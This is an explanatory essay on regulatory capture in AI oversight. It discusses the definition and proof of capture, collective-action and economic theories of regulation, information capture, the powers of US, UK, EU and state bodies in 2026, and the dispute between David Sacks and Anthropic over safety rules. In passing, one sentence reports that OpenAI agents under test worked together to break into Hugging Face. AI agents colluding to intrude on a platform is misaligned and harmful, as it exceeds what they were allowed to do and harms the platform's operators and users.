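# Regulatory capture and the shortage of expertise in bodies that oversee AI

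## What regulatory capture is and who oversees AI

Regulatory capture is a lasting shift of regulation, caused by the regulated industry, away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. Scholars have studied it since the mid-twentieth century, mostly in older industries such as railways, airlines, broadcasting and banking. Since 2023, governments have set up organisations to test or regulate AI developers, and private groups have taken up similar work. An oversight body here means any organisation that tests, audits, licenses or regulates AI developers, whether or not it has legal powers.

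Bodies that oversee AI can fail through regulatory capture. They can also fail because the people in charge know too little about the technology to tell which questions bear on a serious harm, and so spend their effort on minor ones. This can happen without any pressure from industry. The two failures look similar from outside because both lead to weak or misdirected oversight, but they need different remedies, which is a reason to define capture strictly.

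### The definition

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define regulatory capture as a process, or its result, in which an industry by its own "intent and action" directs regulation "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests. This can happen in the law itself or in the way officials apply it.

Under this definition, a single bad decision is not capture. Neither is a rule that benefits an industry only because a regulator blundered or because the rule is good for nearly everyone. The definition covers statutes as well as their enforcement, so an industry can capture a legislature as well as an agency. The word "industry" is partly shorthand, since Carpenter and Moss allow that a trade union or an activist group could divert regulation in the same way.

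The term "public interest" is awkward because, as Engstrom (2013) points out, every claim of capture presupposes some account of it, and so a difficult counterfactual about what policy would otherwise have been. Some people would define the public interest by the repeated choices of democratic majorities, others by a calculation from welfare economics. Carpenter and Moss decline to choose an account and ask only that whoever alleges capture state one that evidence or argument could overturn. In an essay that ProMarket republished, Carpenter offers a more workable benchmark, the statute as Congress passed it and the courts upheld it.

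For AI, that benchmark is often missing. American federal oversight of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) rests on executive orders and voluntary agreements, and no dedicated statute sets a standard for judging it. Specialists also disagree about what regulation is for. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024 and collected 14 distinct goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Because the goals vary so much, some analysts will sometimes see capture where others see a reasonable trade-off between safety and innovation.

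### Degrees and directions

Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture from strong capture by comparing the captured regulation with no regulation at all. Suppose a testing rule would be worth 100 to the public, net of its costs, without industry pressure. If pressure cuts that value to 40, capture is weak, because the public loses 60 but is still better off with the rule than without it. If pressure cuts the value to minus 10, capture is strong, and the public would benefit from scrapping the rule or replacing both it and its agency. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common and that people too often respond to it with a remedy suited only to strong capture.

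This scale measures damage rather than influence, so a rule that officials wrote entirely to please an industry still counts as weakly captured if the public gets some benefit from it. In the ProMarket essay, Carpenter describes the spectrum a little differently, defining strong capture as industry in effect writing and carrying out the policy. The same agency can rate differently under the two versions, so it helps to ask which one a critic means.

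Capture can either add regulation or weaken it. The older literature, including the economist George Stigler's theory that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit, focused on rules that keep competitors out, which help established firms at the expense of new entrants and consumers. Carpenter and Moss call this entry-barrier capture. They call the opposite corrosive capture, in which firms get rules or enforcement made less strict than the legislature intended or than would serve the public interest. They think most plausible cases of recent decades are corrosive. Their examples include rulings from the 1990s and early 2000s in which two federal banking agencies declared that state mortgage laws did not bind the institutions they supervised.

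The remedy for regulatory capture depends on what the industry used it for. If an industry has strongly captured a regulation to block entrants, repeal makes sense. If it has made the regulation ineffective, repeal would give the industry what it wanted, so it is more sensible to start again with a stronger framework.

Public debate about AI capture mostly concerns entry barriers, such as licensing that large developers support and smaller rivals cannot afford. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared instead that rules would be too weak or absent. Some cited industry attempts to widen the open-source exemption in the European Union's AI Act and to raise the computing threshold above which a model counts as advanced. Both fears may be justified, for different firms or even for the same firm on different clauses of one bill.

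### Proving it

From their definition Carpenter and Moss derive a test with three parts. Anyone who claims capture should

- give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn;
- show a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

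Most accusations of capture lack evidence for the third part, that the industry's actions caused the regulator's decisions. In a famous 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer soon to become attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the railroad commission satisfied the public's wish for supervision but supervised almost nothing, and that it would lean further towards the railroads as it aged. Scholars have long quoted the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it proves only that one interested lawyer predicted it. They regard the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into American air travel, as probably the nearest thing to a complete demonstration of capture, but even there they are not satisfied with the evidence of what the airlines did to cause its decisions.

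Capture is difficult to identify when a regulator adopts a rule the industry also wanted. The American limit on cotton dust in textile mills, which protects workers' lungs, led to such a dispute. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noted in 1992 that large firms had stopped asking for changes after paying to comply, and he presumed that they now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. But firms do not shape a rule just by ceasing to complain about it, and Carpenter and Moss answer that rules also last because of inertia, the many points at which American lawmaking can stall, or public support.

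A hypothetical case shows how the test applies to AI. A regulator requires every developer of a frontier model to check before release whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon. The largest developers already run these checks and lobbied for the rule. A smaller rival now has to pay for the checks too.

The test starts with an account of the public interest, which here is preventing a mass-casualty attack at a tolerable cost. Evidence that the checks detect nothing would overturn the case for the rule. If they do detect dangerous models, the rule has moved policy towards the public interest, and the charge of capture fails at the second part of the test. This holds even if an internal memo shows that the large developers hoped to hurt their rival, because a bad motive is not enough without a bad outcome. But if the rule also accepts results only from laboratories above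 a certain size, which does nothing for detection, and the record shows that the large developers drafted that clause, then the clause has both the outcome and the cause that the test requires. One such clause is a lapse, but if the regulator keeps accepting them, the pattern is weak capture, and the remedy is to remove those clauses and keep the rule.

A match between what an agency does and what firms want is weak evidence of regulatory capture. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter, 2014) lists other possible causes, including ordinary political representation and public and private interests that happen to coincide.

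Carpenter and Moss concede that their strict standard, which requires proof of intent, may lead them to miss real cases of capture. They accept this because they think false alarms are much more common. Missed cases may be a bigger problem with AI because, as Wei and colleagues note, most information about industry influence is not public. A failure to prove capture is therefore only weak evidence that a body is independent. Accusations of capture also deserve some distrust. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, argues that those who lose a fight over a rule are more likely than the winners to call the process captured, and examines the idea using 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration. Wei and colleagues have similar doubts about some companies that allege capture in AI debates.

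### Failures that are not capture

Incompetence is the failure most similar to regulatory capture. An oversight body might spend a year on the wording of chatbot disclaimers because none of its managers can judge a test of a model's hacking ability. Such a body has an expertise gap, meaning that its staff and leaders lack technical knowledge it needs. If no firm steered it towards disclaimers, it has failed without being captured. Better hiring might help, but tighter rules on gifts or job changes would not. The distinction between incompetence and capture becomes less clear once firms notice the gap and begin to supply the missing judgement themselves.

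Political direction is harder to classify, as the American testing centre, CAISSI, illustrates. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story of November 2026, cites two anonymous former officials who said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. Under the three-part test, a president's instruction is politics, and counts as capture only if firms worked to obtain it and it then turned the centre against the public interest. The story gives no evidence that firms worked to obtain this request. It also reports that OpenAI, one of the largest developers, had urged policymakers to give the centre more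 money and support. That is hard to reconcile with firms simply wanting the centre silenced, though a firm might also want a well-funded tester that it expects to get along with.

Ordinary consultation is not capture either. Firms comment on draft rules, answer questions and explain their systems. Wei and colleagues regard some of this as both inevitable and desirable, because it gives regulators technical knowledge and insight into what companies are doing internally. The need is acute in AI because the developer holds the unreleased model, the training records and the logs of its own failed tests. If the developer won't talk to an evaluator, the evaluator can examine only the public product, when it is too late to advise against release. A regulator who wrote rules in the same isolation could easily require tests that measure nothing useful.

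The interviewees were asked how far consultation had turned into capture by early 2024. Most did not believe that American AI policy was captured, though many disliked how much influence industry already had. The interviews predate nearly all the arrangements described below.

### What the AI oversight bodies may legally do

The form capture could take depends on a body's powers. A body that cannot make or enforce rules cannot put up entry barriers by itself, but there is a danger that its staff will soften, delay or withhold findings. Among the main bodies that oversee frontier AI in late 2026, only the EU AI Office and the American states can make legally binding demands.

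The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is part of NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present name in autumn 2026, when President Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its functions, which include helping industry develop voluntary standards, making voluntary agreements with developers, and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. None of the listed functions allows the centre to demand a model, delay a release or fine anyone. The centre is also meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation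 of American technologies by foreign governments". Staff who take the industry's side in that work are following their mandate, though an observer could easily mistake this for capture.

An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 created a separate federal arrangement for models before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes classified benchmarks under the National Security Agency and a government-managed review window, all voluntary in form. The order disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nevertheless calls the result a de facto licensing system, and reports that the administration had not released the framework to the public by 13 October. If he is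 right about the practice, outsiders cannot read the terms that developers must meet or check whom the system favours.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the British government but has no regulatory powers. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists this as a trait shared by the original British, American and Japanese institutes. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, calls the British institute far larger and more powerful than the American one. That description applies to its resources and standing, because legally it too depends on developers' consent.

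The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under the Act, the Commission can require documents and information from a developer, evaluate a model (with access to source code if needed), and order the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A firm would gain more from capturing the AI Office than from capturing any of these other bodies, because the office could be strict with a rival or lenient with an incumbent.

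American states have begun to pass their own AI laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law gives the state the power to approve models before release.

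Private evaluators, the non-profit groups and companies that test models from outside, have no public authority. Their agreement with the developer determines what they may see and usually what they may publish. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, commits each company to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord is not legally binding, carries no penalties, names no agency to supervise compliance, and does not specify who the auditors will be or what they must test. According to Sanger, the companies also promised to embed outside experts in their development work and give them the power to blow the whistle.

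## How a small group of firms can outweigh the public

Six companies signed the White House accord, and their models could help or harm hundreds of millions of people. Economists have argued since the 1960s that a small group with a lot at stake per member often beats a large one, despite having fewer votes, because its members have more reason to take part.

### Why small groups organise

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that people who share an interest will not necessarily act together to further it. If air fares fall, a passenger benefits whether or not she campaigned for the cut. Her own effort hardly changes the outcome in a large group, so she does better to leave the campaigning to others, which economists call free riding. The others reason the same way and nobody campaigns, even if they all agree on the goal. Olson concluded that a large group of self-interested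 people will act only if they are coerced or if each member gets a separate reward for helping. He thought most trade unions needed some form of compulsory membership to survive.

Suppose a rule moves $100 million a year from 100 million people to four firms, in equal shares. Each person loses one dollar and each firm gains $25 million. The public loses as much in total as the firms gain, but only the firms have a financial reason to fight over the rule. An hour spent reading the draft is worth more to most people than the dollar they would save in a year, even if a letter to the regulator were certain to defeat the rule. A firm that spends $2 million on lawyers can expect to gain money within the year if they raise the chance of getting the rule by more than eight percentage points.

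Small groups have free riders too. Together, the four firms should be willing to spend that $2 million if it improves their chances by more than two percentage points. A firm deciding alone needs eight points, so some lobbying that would be worth the money to the group never happens. If one firm stood to get $70 million and the others $10 million each, the firm with the most to gain would need only about three points and would probably pay for all the lobbying itself. Olson described this as a surprising tendency for the small to exploit the great.

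The dollar-a-head example fits AI imperfectly. If a model could help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack, each person has far more than a dollar at stake. People would still free ride, because one person's effort changes almost nothing, but those who are frightened enough may vote on the issue. Olson also warned that his theory was of little use for studying philanthropic groups. Wealthy donors pay for much of the organised advocacy for AI safety, so the public has advocates that the dollar-a-head calculation doesn't include.

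### Regulation as something an industry acquires

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler used this kind of reasoning to explain why industries acquire regulation for their own benefit. He argued that this is usually the case, but noted exceptions such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards.

According to Stigler, an industry can seek four things from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products (butter producers want to suppress margarine), and price-fixing. He expected firms usually to prefer entry control to cash, because new rivals would claim a share of any subsidy. By his estimate, American limits on oil imports cost consumers about $5 billion a year. The oil industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, except that refiners would have had to share it with every new refinery.

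An industry that wants favours from a political party has to give it votes and resources, for example by contributing to campaigns or employing party workers. A legislator who refuses favours to ten industries faces ten determined opponents at the next election. The voters he has protected barely notice, because each favour would have cost them little. Stigler thought the political system acts on the strong preferences of majorities, and many of those of minorities, but disregards the weak preferences of both.

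His evidence on entry includes the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a single new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. Interstate trucking companies also needed a federal licence. Their number fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to under 16,000 in 1959, even though the freight they hauled grew greatly and thousands of licence applications arrived every year.

Stigler also ran a statistical test on the weight limits that American states imposed on trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks threatened railways mainly on short hauls, so if railways influenced the limits, states where rail freight travelled long distances should have allowed heavier trucks, and they did. States with more trucks on farms and better roads also allowed heavier ones. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel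 trucks, though for six-wheel trucks the estimated effect of road quality was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The railways' influence was clearer in Texas and Louisiana, which limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

Stigler's evidence on occupational licensing is weaker. He expected large occupations, and those concentrated in cities, to win licensing laws earlier, and tested this on 11 occupations, from barbers to veterinarians. Nine of the 22 estimates were statistically significant, all in the expected direction, but he conceded that the results were "not robust". Licensed professions earned more on average than unlicensed ones, $8,741 a year against $5,768. But licensing could itself raise incomes by keeping out competitors, and Stigler merely assumed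 that the difference had existed before licensing.

According to a critique in ProMarket, these findings are far from compelling because they come from two brief case studies and very basic regressions. The trucking result also fits another theory, since a regulator who cared only about the public would let heavier trucks onto better roads too. Within about a decade of Stigler's article, Congress had removed much of the regulation that protected established airlines and truckers.

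A larger problem for the theory was the growth of environmental, health and safety rules, many of which the regulated industries opposed. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) quotes a retrospective by the economist Sam Peltzman, who accepts that capture fits trucking and licensing but finds this newer "social regulation" hard to explain in the same way. The post argues that capture is more likely where government sets prices and conditions of entry. Most AI oversight so far consists of testing and disclosure, which makes it closer to environmental regulation. A compulsory licence to train or release a model would give officials control over entry, making Stigler's evidence much more relevant.

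### Why neither side gets everything

Peltzman had already revised the theory in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). Stigler's version explains why an industry wins but not why it stops short of total victory. Peltzman's politician sets a price so as to win as much support as possible. Support, M, falls as the price p rises, because buyers resent it, and rises with the industry's profit π, because grateful firms supply money and votes. The best price for the politician satisfies

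M_π × (dπ/dp) = −M_p

The left side is the support gained from the extra profit that a slightly higher price brings, and the right side is the support lost among buyers. Profit peaks at the price a monopolist would choose, so dπ/dp is zero there. A small price cut from that point costs the industry almost nothing and pleases every buyer, so a politician who wants any of their votes will make it.

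In a simplified example, each unit of a product costs $20 to supply, and buyers take 100 − p units at a price of p dollars. Competition would push the price to $20, while a monopolist would charge $60 and earn $1,600. Cutting the price from $60 to $55 costs the firms $25 and benefits buyers by $212.50. The gain and loss are much closer near the competitive price, where an increase from $20 to $25 gives the firms $375 and costs buyers $387.50. A politician who values a dollar of profit as much as three dollars of benefit to buyers will choose a price of $52. Even one who values it as much as ten will choose about $58, which is still below the monopoly price.

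At $52 the firms still earn $1,536, or 96 per cent of the monopoly profit. So an industry can earn nearly the full monopoly profit even if it doesn't get the price it wants.

The same reasoning applies to the strictness of AI rules. A regulator who leans towards developers will still adopt safety duties that voters care about and that cost the firms little. One who leans the other way will still spare firms a burden that would hurt them badly and that voters would hardly notice. Because both regulators compromise, developers may have influence even when they dislike a rule, and a concession to them is not proof of capture. A frightening incident should make officials stricter, because it increases the support they would lose by doing nothing.

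### Bootleggers and Baptists

Yandle (1983), in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, explains how a rule that serves private interests can gain public support. Yandle, an economist, joined a White House council in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and that some feared he would succeed in getting rid of them.

Yandle's title comes from the laws that closed American bars on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, also supported them because the laws shut down their legal competition. He adds that regulators were content too, since the law was easy to administer. Regulators try to limit their risk of making mistakes and the trouble of enforcement, so they tend to prefer simple, uniform rules. In his view, such rules also have "a false ring of fairness".

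In AI, people who fear a catastrophe would play the Baptists, and a large developer that expects a rule to hurt its rivals would play the bootlegger. The comparison doesn't show whether the rule is good, since safety advocates may be right about dangerous models. Private interests matter more to the form a rule takes than to whether it is justified. A tax on Sunday drinks might have deterred as much drinking as a ban without handing the trade to bootleggers, and there is usually more than one way to make developers test their models.

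Opponents of regulation can form the same kind of coalition. Researchers who value open science, and people who worry about a few companies controlling a powerful technology, make a principled case against licensing. Firms that only want to avoid the expense can use the same arguments.

### Strict rules or weak ones

The economic theory predicts that developers will seek rules that raise their profits, but not whether those rules will be strict or weak. A large developer gains from a strict rule if the business it takes from rivals is worth more than the added cost of complying. Otherwise it does better with a weak rule or none. The same firm can seek different rules in different places. In 2023 Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to keep its general-purpose models out of the AI Act's high-risk category. Three years later the company called for mandatory national safety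 regulation in the United States.

Much depends on whether a rule costs larger firms more. Suppose every developer of a frontier model must pay $10 million for an annual audit. The table compares three imaginary developers, with and without an exemption for those with annual revenue below $500 million.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Audit cost as a share of revenue | Share with the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
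| Large | $20 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Medium | $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Small | $50 million | 20% | 0% |

Without the exemption, the audit costs the small developer 400 times as large a share of its revenue as it costs the large one. If the small developer's profit margin is 10 per cent, the audit costs twice its annual profit and will probably drive it out of the market. If it would otherwise have grown and taken $60 million a year in profit from the large developer, the large developer gains $50 million a year from the rule after paying for its own audit. That gives it a selfish reason to support the rule.

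With the exemption, the small firm survives, and the large firm pays $10 million without getting rid of that rival. This makes the large firm's support for the rule harder to explain as an attempt to block entry. The large firm could still have other selfish motives, such as heading off a stricter law or burdening the medium-sized firm, which pays a share more than 30 times as large.

The exemption also creates a cliff, because a developer that grows from $490 million to $510 million in revenue then owes $10 million, half of the revenue it added. It might hold back its growth or sell itself to a larger company. A levy of 0.05 per cent of revenue would avoid the cliff. It would still collect $10 million from the large developer, but only $300,000 from the medium one and $25,000 from the small one. A public body could use the money to pay for the audits.

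Exemptions can also reduce safety, because revenue measures a developer's ability to pay, not how dangerous its models are. A developer with billions from investors and almost no sales could train a highly capable model and stay below the revenue threshold, as could one that gives its models away. One solution is to audit developers based on their models' capabilities and use revenue only to determine who pays.

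Stigler noticed that small firms tend to do better in politics than in the market. When the government first divided up oil import quotas, the smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily oil use, while the largest got only 3.8 per cent. Exemptions for small AI developers fit that pattern and are a reason to doubt that the biggest companies always write the rules.

### The dispute over who is seeking capture

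In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic had backed California's transparency law. Jack Clark, a co-founder, replied that the company would have preferred a federal standard but that Congress moves slowly on large legislative packages. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he also argued that simple rules could benefit the whole industry if thresholds protected start-ups.

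The dispute grew after July 2026, when OpenAI agents being tested worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which urged companies and the government to slow development so that safety work could keep up. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes his reason for preferring regulation of all American frontier companies, which is that it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Within a day, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed to match Amodei's plan for outside evaluators to work inside the companies. According to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had just published the company's call for mandatory national regulation, which also endorsed four pending California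 bills.

Amodei became more specific on 30 November, when he set out five principles for legislation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, lists several of them. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block a model's release, and even a company's internal training or use of it. Amodei also wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

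Sacks had attacked an earlier version of this idea in August, when the proposal was for a body like FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his prediction that models would wait in line for approval, China would win, and the result would be "pure regulatory capture".

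In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces, Sacks responded differently to Amodei's September essay, telling Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down. He argued that their companies need nobody's permission because they have a duopoly at the frontier and say their lead is growing. He added that they already have commercial reasons for caution, since they could face enormous product-liability claims if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack.

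This reply depends on how far ahead the two companies are. Sacks says that their competitors "aren't even at the frontier". But Erick Erickson, who sides with Sacks in a Townhall column, writes that Meta's open models, which anyone can download and run, are only about four months behind the best closed ones. If that is right, a six-month pause by Anthropic and OpenAI would let others overtake them, which is why Amodei wants a rule that binds everyone. Shorter delays are possible without such a rule. Amodei says that Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

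An agreement between the two companies to slow down would also raise antitrust problems. Amodei wrote that it would help if the government mediated or at least enabled such discussions, and Sacks accused the companies of wanting to suspend antitrust law to form a cartel. Stigler's theory gives some grounds for suspicion, because he expected industries to seek government-approved limits on competition. But a joint slowdown could serve the public if the models it delays are dangerous enough.

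Critics of audits often prefer liability, meaning that companies pay for the harm their products cause. Erickson's column, which he says Claude wrote with only a few edits from him, argues that a large company can absorb the fixed cost of an audit more easily than a start-up can, whereas liability grows with what a product does. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues more broadly for relying on existing general law. He draws on Olson and Stigler to argue that the largest technology companies will shape any AI-specific rules, and he doubts that legislators can know enough to write good ones. Liability avoids the fixed-cost problem, but courts award damages only after the harm, and no developer could compensate the victims of a mass-casualty attack. A law could require audits and leave liability in place.

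Meta's interests differ from a start-up's. Erickson puts its profit last year at over $60 billion, so it could easily pay for audits. It would have more to lose from limits on releasing open models, which a regulator might impose because a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in a 2024 open letter that open models keep power from concentrating in a few companies and are safer because outsiders can examine them. That argument also serves Meta's business, which does not make it wrong. Smaller open-model developers may be unable to afford an audit, and they also cannot withdraw a released model that fails one.

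Much of the dispute concerns sincerity. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also cited the commentator Liron Shapira, who agrees that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried but thinks the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem it can handle. In Yandle's terms, a company can be both a Baptist and a bootlegger. Knowing whether a company is sincere does little to settle a charge of capture, which also requires a harmful outcome. Amodei's November principles are proposals for legislation, so accusing them of capture means predicting what such a law would do.

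### How the accusation can serve an industry

A company that wants no rules can also benefit from accusations of capture, which make opposition to a safety law sound like a defence of small firms and the public. If the accusation defeats a law that would have served the public, the industry escapes regulation. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture when firms bring it about. Venture capitalists like Sacks have a financial interest in avoiding regulation, since they do better if the young companies they invest in face few costs. Neither that interest nor Anthropic's size proves bad faith.

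The details of a bill are a better way to judge both sides. A critic whose main concern is start-ups should be more willing to accept an audit rule once it exempts them or bases its fees on revenue. If he still rejects it, he needs another argument, such as Dickinson's doubts about what legislators can know or Sacks's fear of losing to China. A large developer that says it wants safety should accept an exemption for small firms whose models pose little danger. If it insists on a flat fee for everyone, or on a testing standard that only it can meet, there is much more reason to suspect capture.

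## What happens when the regulator depends on firms for information

Writing safety rules for AI models requires knowing what the models can do, and the developers usually know most about that. Economists call it an information asymmetry when a regulated firm knows facts about its product that the regulator does not. The firm may be able to withhold damaging facts, or to send so much material that the regulator cannot find the facts that matter. Either can give the firm control over the regulator's decisions, an outcome called information capture.

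### The price of an official's silence

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) models how a regulatory agency can withhold facts that would damage a firm. Congress sets the terms on which the firm operates but lacks the time and expertise to investigate it. The agency investigates for Congress and may discover what the firm is hiding. The firm gains if the agency doesn't report what it finds.

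Congress doesn't know how good the firm's technology is. It pays the firm's costs, plus a fee for the effort of reducing them. It can observe the final cost, but a high cost might mean either bad technology or idle managers. Suppose bad technology adds $10 to the cost of each unit, and lowering the unit cost by x dollars takes effort worth x²/2 million dollars. If Congress asks a firm with bad technology to lower its unit cost by $15, it has to pay a fee of $112.5 million. A firm with good technology can pretend that its technology is bad and collect the same fee. Because its unit cost starts $10 lower, it reaches the same final cost with a reduction of only $5, which takes effort worth $12.5 million, and it keeps the other $100 million.

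If the agency finds proof of the good technology and reports it, Congress can cut the fee and the firm loses that $100 million. The firm would therefore spend up to $100 million on the agency's silence, but much of the value would be lost on the way. A bribe exposes both sides to prosecution, an official would rather have cash than expensive dinners, and favouring a firm may trouble someone who believes in public service. Laffont and Tirole assume that it costs the firm 1 + λ dollars to give the agency something worth one dollar. Congress can then keep the agency honest if

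reward for reporting ≥ firm's gain from silence / (1 + λ)

If λ is 4, the agency gets only $1 of value for every $5 the firm spends. The firm's best offer is worth $20 million to the agency, so Congress must pay the agency at least $20 million more for reporting the proof than for reporting that it found nothing. A generous fixed salary does not meet this condition, because officials receive it whatever they report.

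Few governments would pay a bonus on that scale, but they could make the firm's offers less valuable, for example by restricting the jobs officials may take after they leave. If each dollar the firm spent were worth only five cents to the agency, a bonus of $5 million would be enough.

Laffont and Tirole concentrate on a different response, reducing the firm's gain from silence. If Congress asks a firm with bad technology to lower its unit cost by only $10, the fee falls to $50 million. A firm with good technology could collect that fee with no effort, so it gains $50 million from silence and the necessary reward falls to $10 million. The drawback is that a firm that really has bad technology now lowers its unit cost by $10 instead of $15.

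The threat of capture can make regulation worse even if nobody pays a bribe. Laffont and Tirole compare actual attempts at collusion to the tip of an iceberg, and the rules meant to prevent it to the larger part underwater. Under Carpenter and Moss's strict definition, this harm is not capture, since the firm need not have done anything. It would also be hard to notice, because there would be no corrupt officials for an investigator to find.

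In the model, Congress also gives the agency less discretion as interest groups become better organised. A legislature that distrusts its AI agency might likewise set a fixed computing threshold instead of letting officials judge each AI model. Officials would then have less to hide, but the rule would treat harmless and dangerous models alike if they used the same amount of computing power.

In Laffont and Tirole's model, a group's influence depends on what it wants as well as on what it can pay. The agency's only power is to withhold information from Congress, so a group that benefits from the truth gains nothing by paying the agency. Laffont and Tirole give the example of a factory whose pollution rises with its output. Congress orders less output when it is badly informed about the factory's technology, so the agency's silence benefits local environmentalists as well as the firm. Consumers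 want more output, so they have no influence. In AI, a developer might want an official to hide a dangerous test result, but a safety group that wants the result published would gain nothing from the official's silence.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, an official can hide proof but cannot invent it. But tests of AI models often give ambiguous results, and experts may disagree about whether a model that helps with part of a dangerous task would help a real attacker, so a bonus for damaging reports might lead officials to exaggerate.

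In the model, the agency's chance of discovering the truth is also fixed, perhaps by its budget. But an AI developer can change that chance by giving more or less access. The American and British testing centres depend on voluntary agreements, so an official there might soften a report to keep the developer's cooperation, even if the developer offered nothing else.

Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress serves the public, which they admit is an oversimplification. Tai (2025), in *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators*, models a case in which delegating to an agency may protect against the capture of elected politicians. In the model, an outside organisation supplies the key information, and it can produce better information for the agency than for a political leader because of the agency official's own policy preferences. An agency that stands between firms and politicians can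 therefore be useful even if it sometimes withholds information from the politicians.

Outsiders can also challenge the agency. In a companion paper, Laffont and Tirole consider a hearing at which watchdog groups can try to change the regulator's proposal. But they can do this only if they have the resources to study it.

### Too much information

Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, explains how a firm can gain control of a rule by supplying too much information. American agencies must consider every comment they receive on a proposed rule. Appellate courts limit the length of briefs, and trial judges can exclude evidence that wastes time, but agencies have no similar filter. The people who submit comments bear none of the burden of reading them, and Wagner adds that court rulings encourage them to submit far too much.

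Suppose ten firms each file 400 technical pages and a specialist reads 20 pages an hour. Reading everything once would take 200 hours, or five working weeks. An advocacy group with one analyst would need the same five weeks to check the firms' claims, and would have to start again with the next rule. It would also struggle to explain to donors why a dispute on page 2,600 matters. Wagner expects groups like this to drop out. The agency then hears mostly from the firms, which can threaten to sue over any technical point it handles badly. Officials will probably give in on some points, especially if they are short of time. Wagner thinks that even staff who believe in the agency's mission may be relieved to let industry write the rule.

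Flooding an agency with information can work even when its officials are honest and determined to resist. It can also happen by accident, if well-funded firms answer every question at length. Accidental flooding lacks the intent that capture requires, but it may harm the public just as much.

Wagner's main examples are American pollution rules, most of which get little public attention. She cites a search which found that major newspapers had mentioned only about 15 per cent of 90 toxic air emission standards over 20 years. This is evidence that few outsiders were watching, but it does not show that long filings changed the standards. Steven Croley, a legal scholar whom Wagner cites as a sceptic, found little or no support for the theory and argued that rival groups will expose biased information. Wagner answers that rivals cannot do this once they have stopped taking part.

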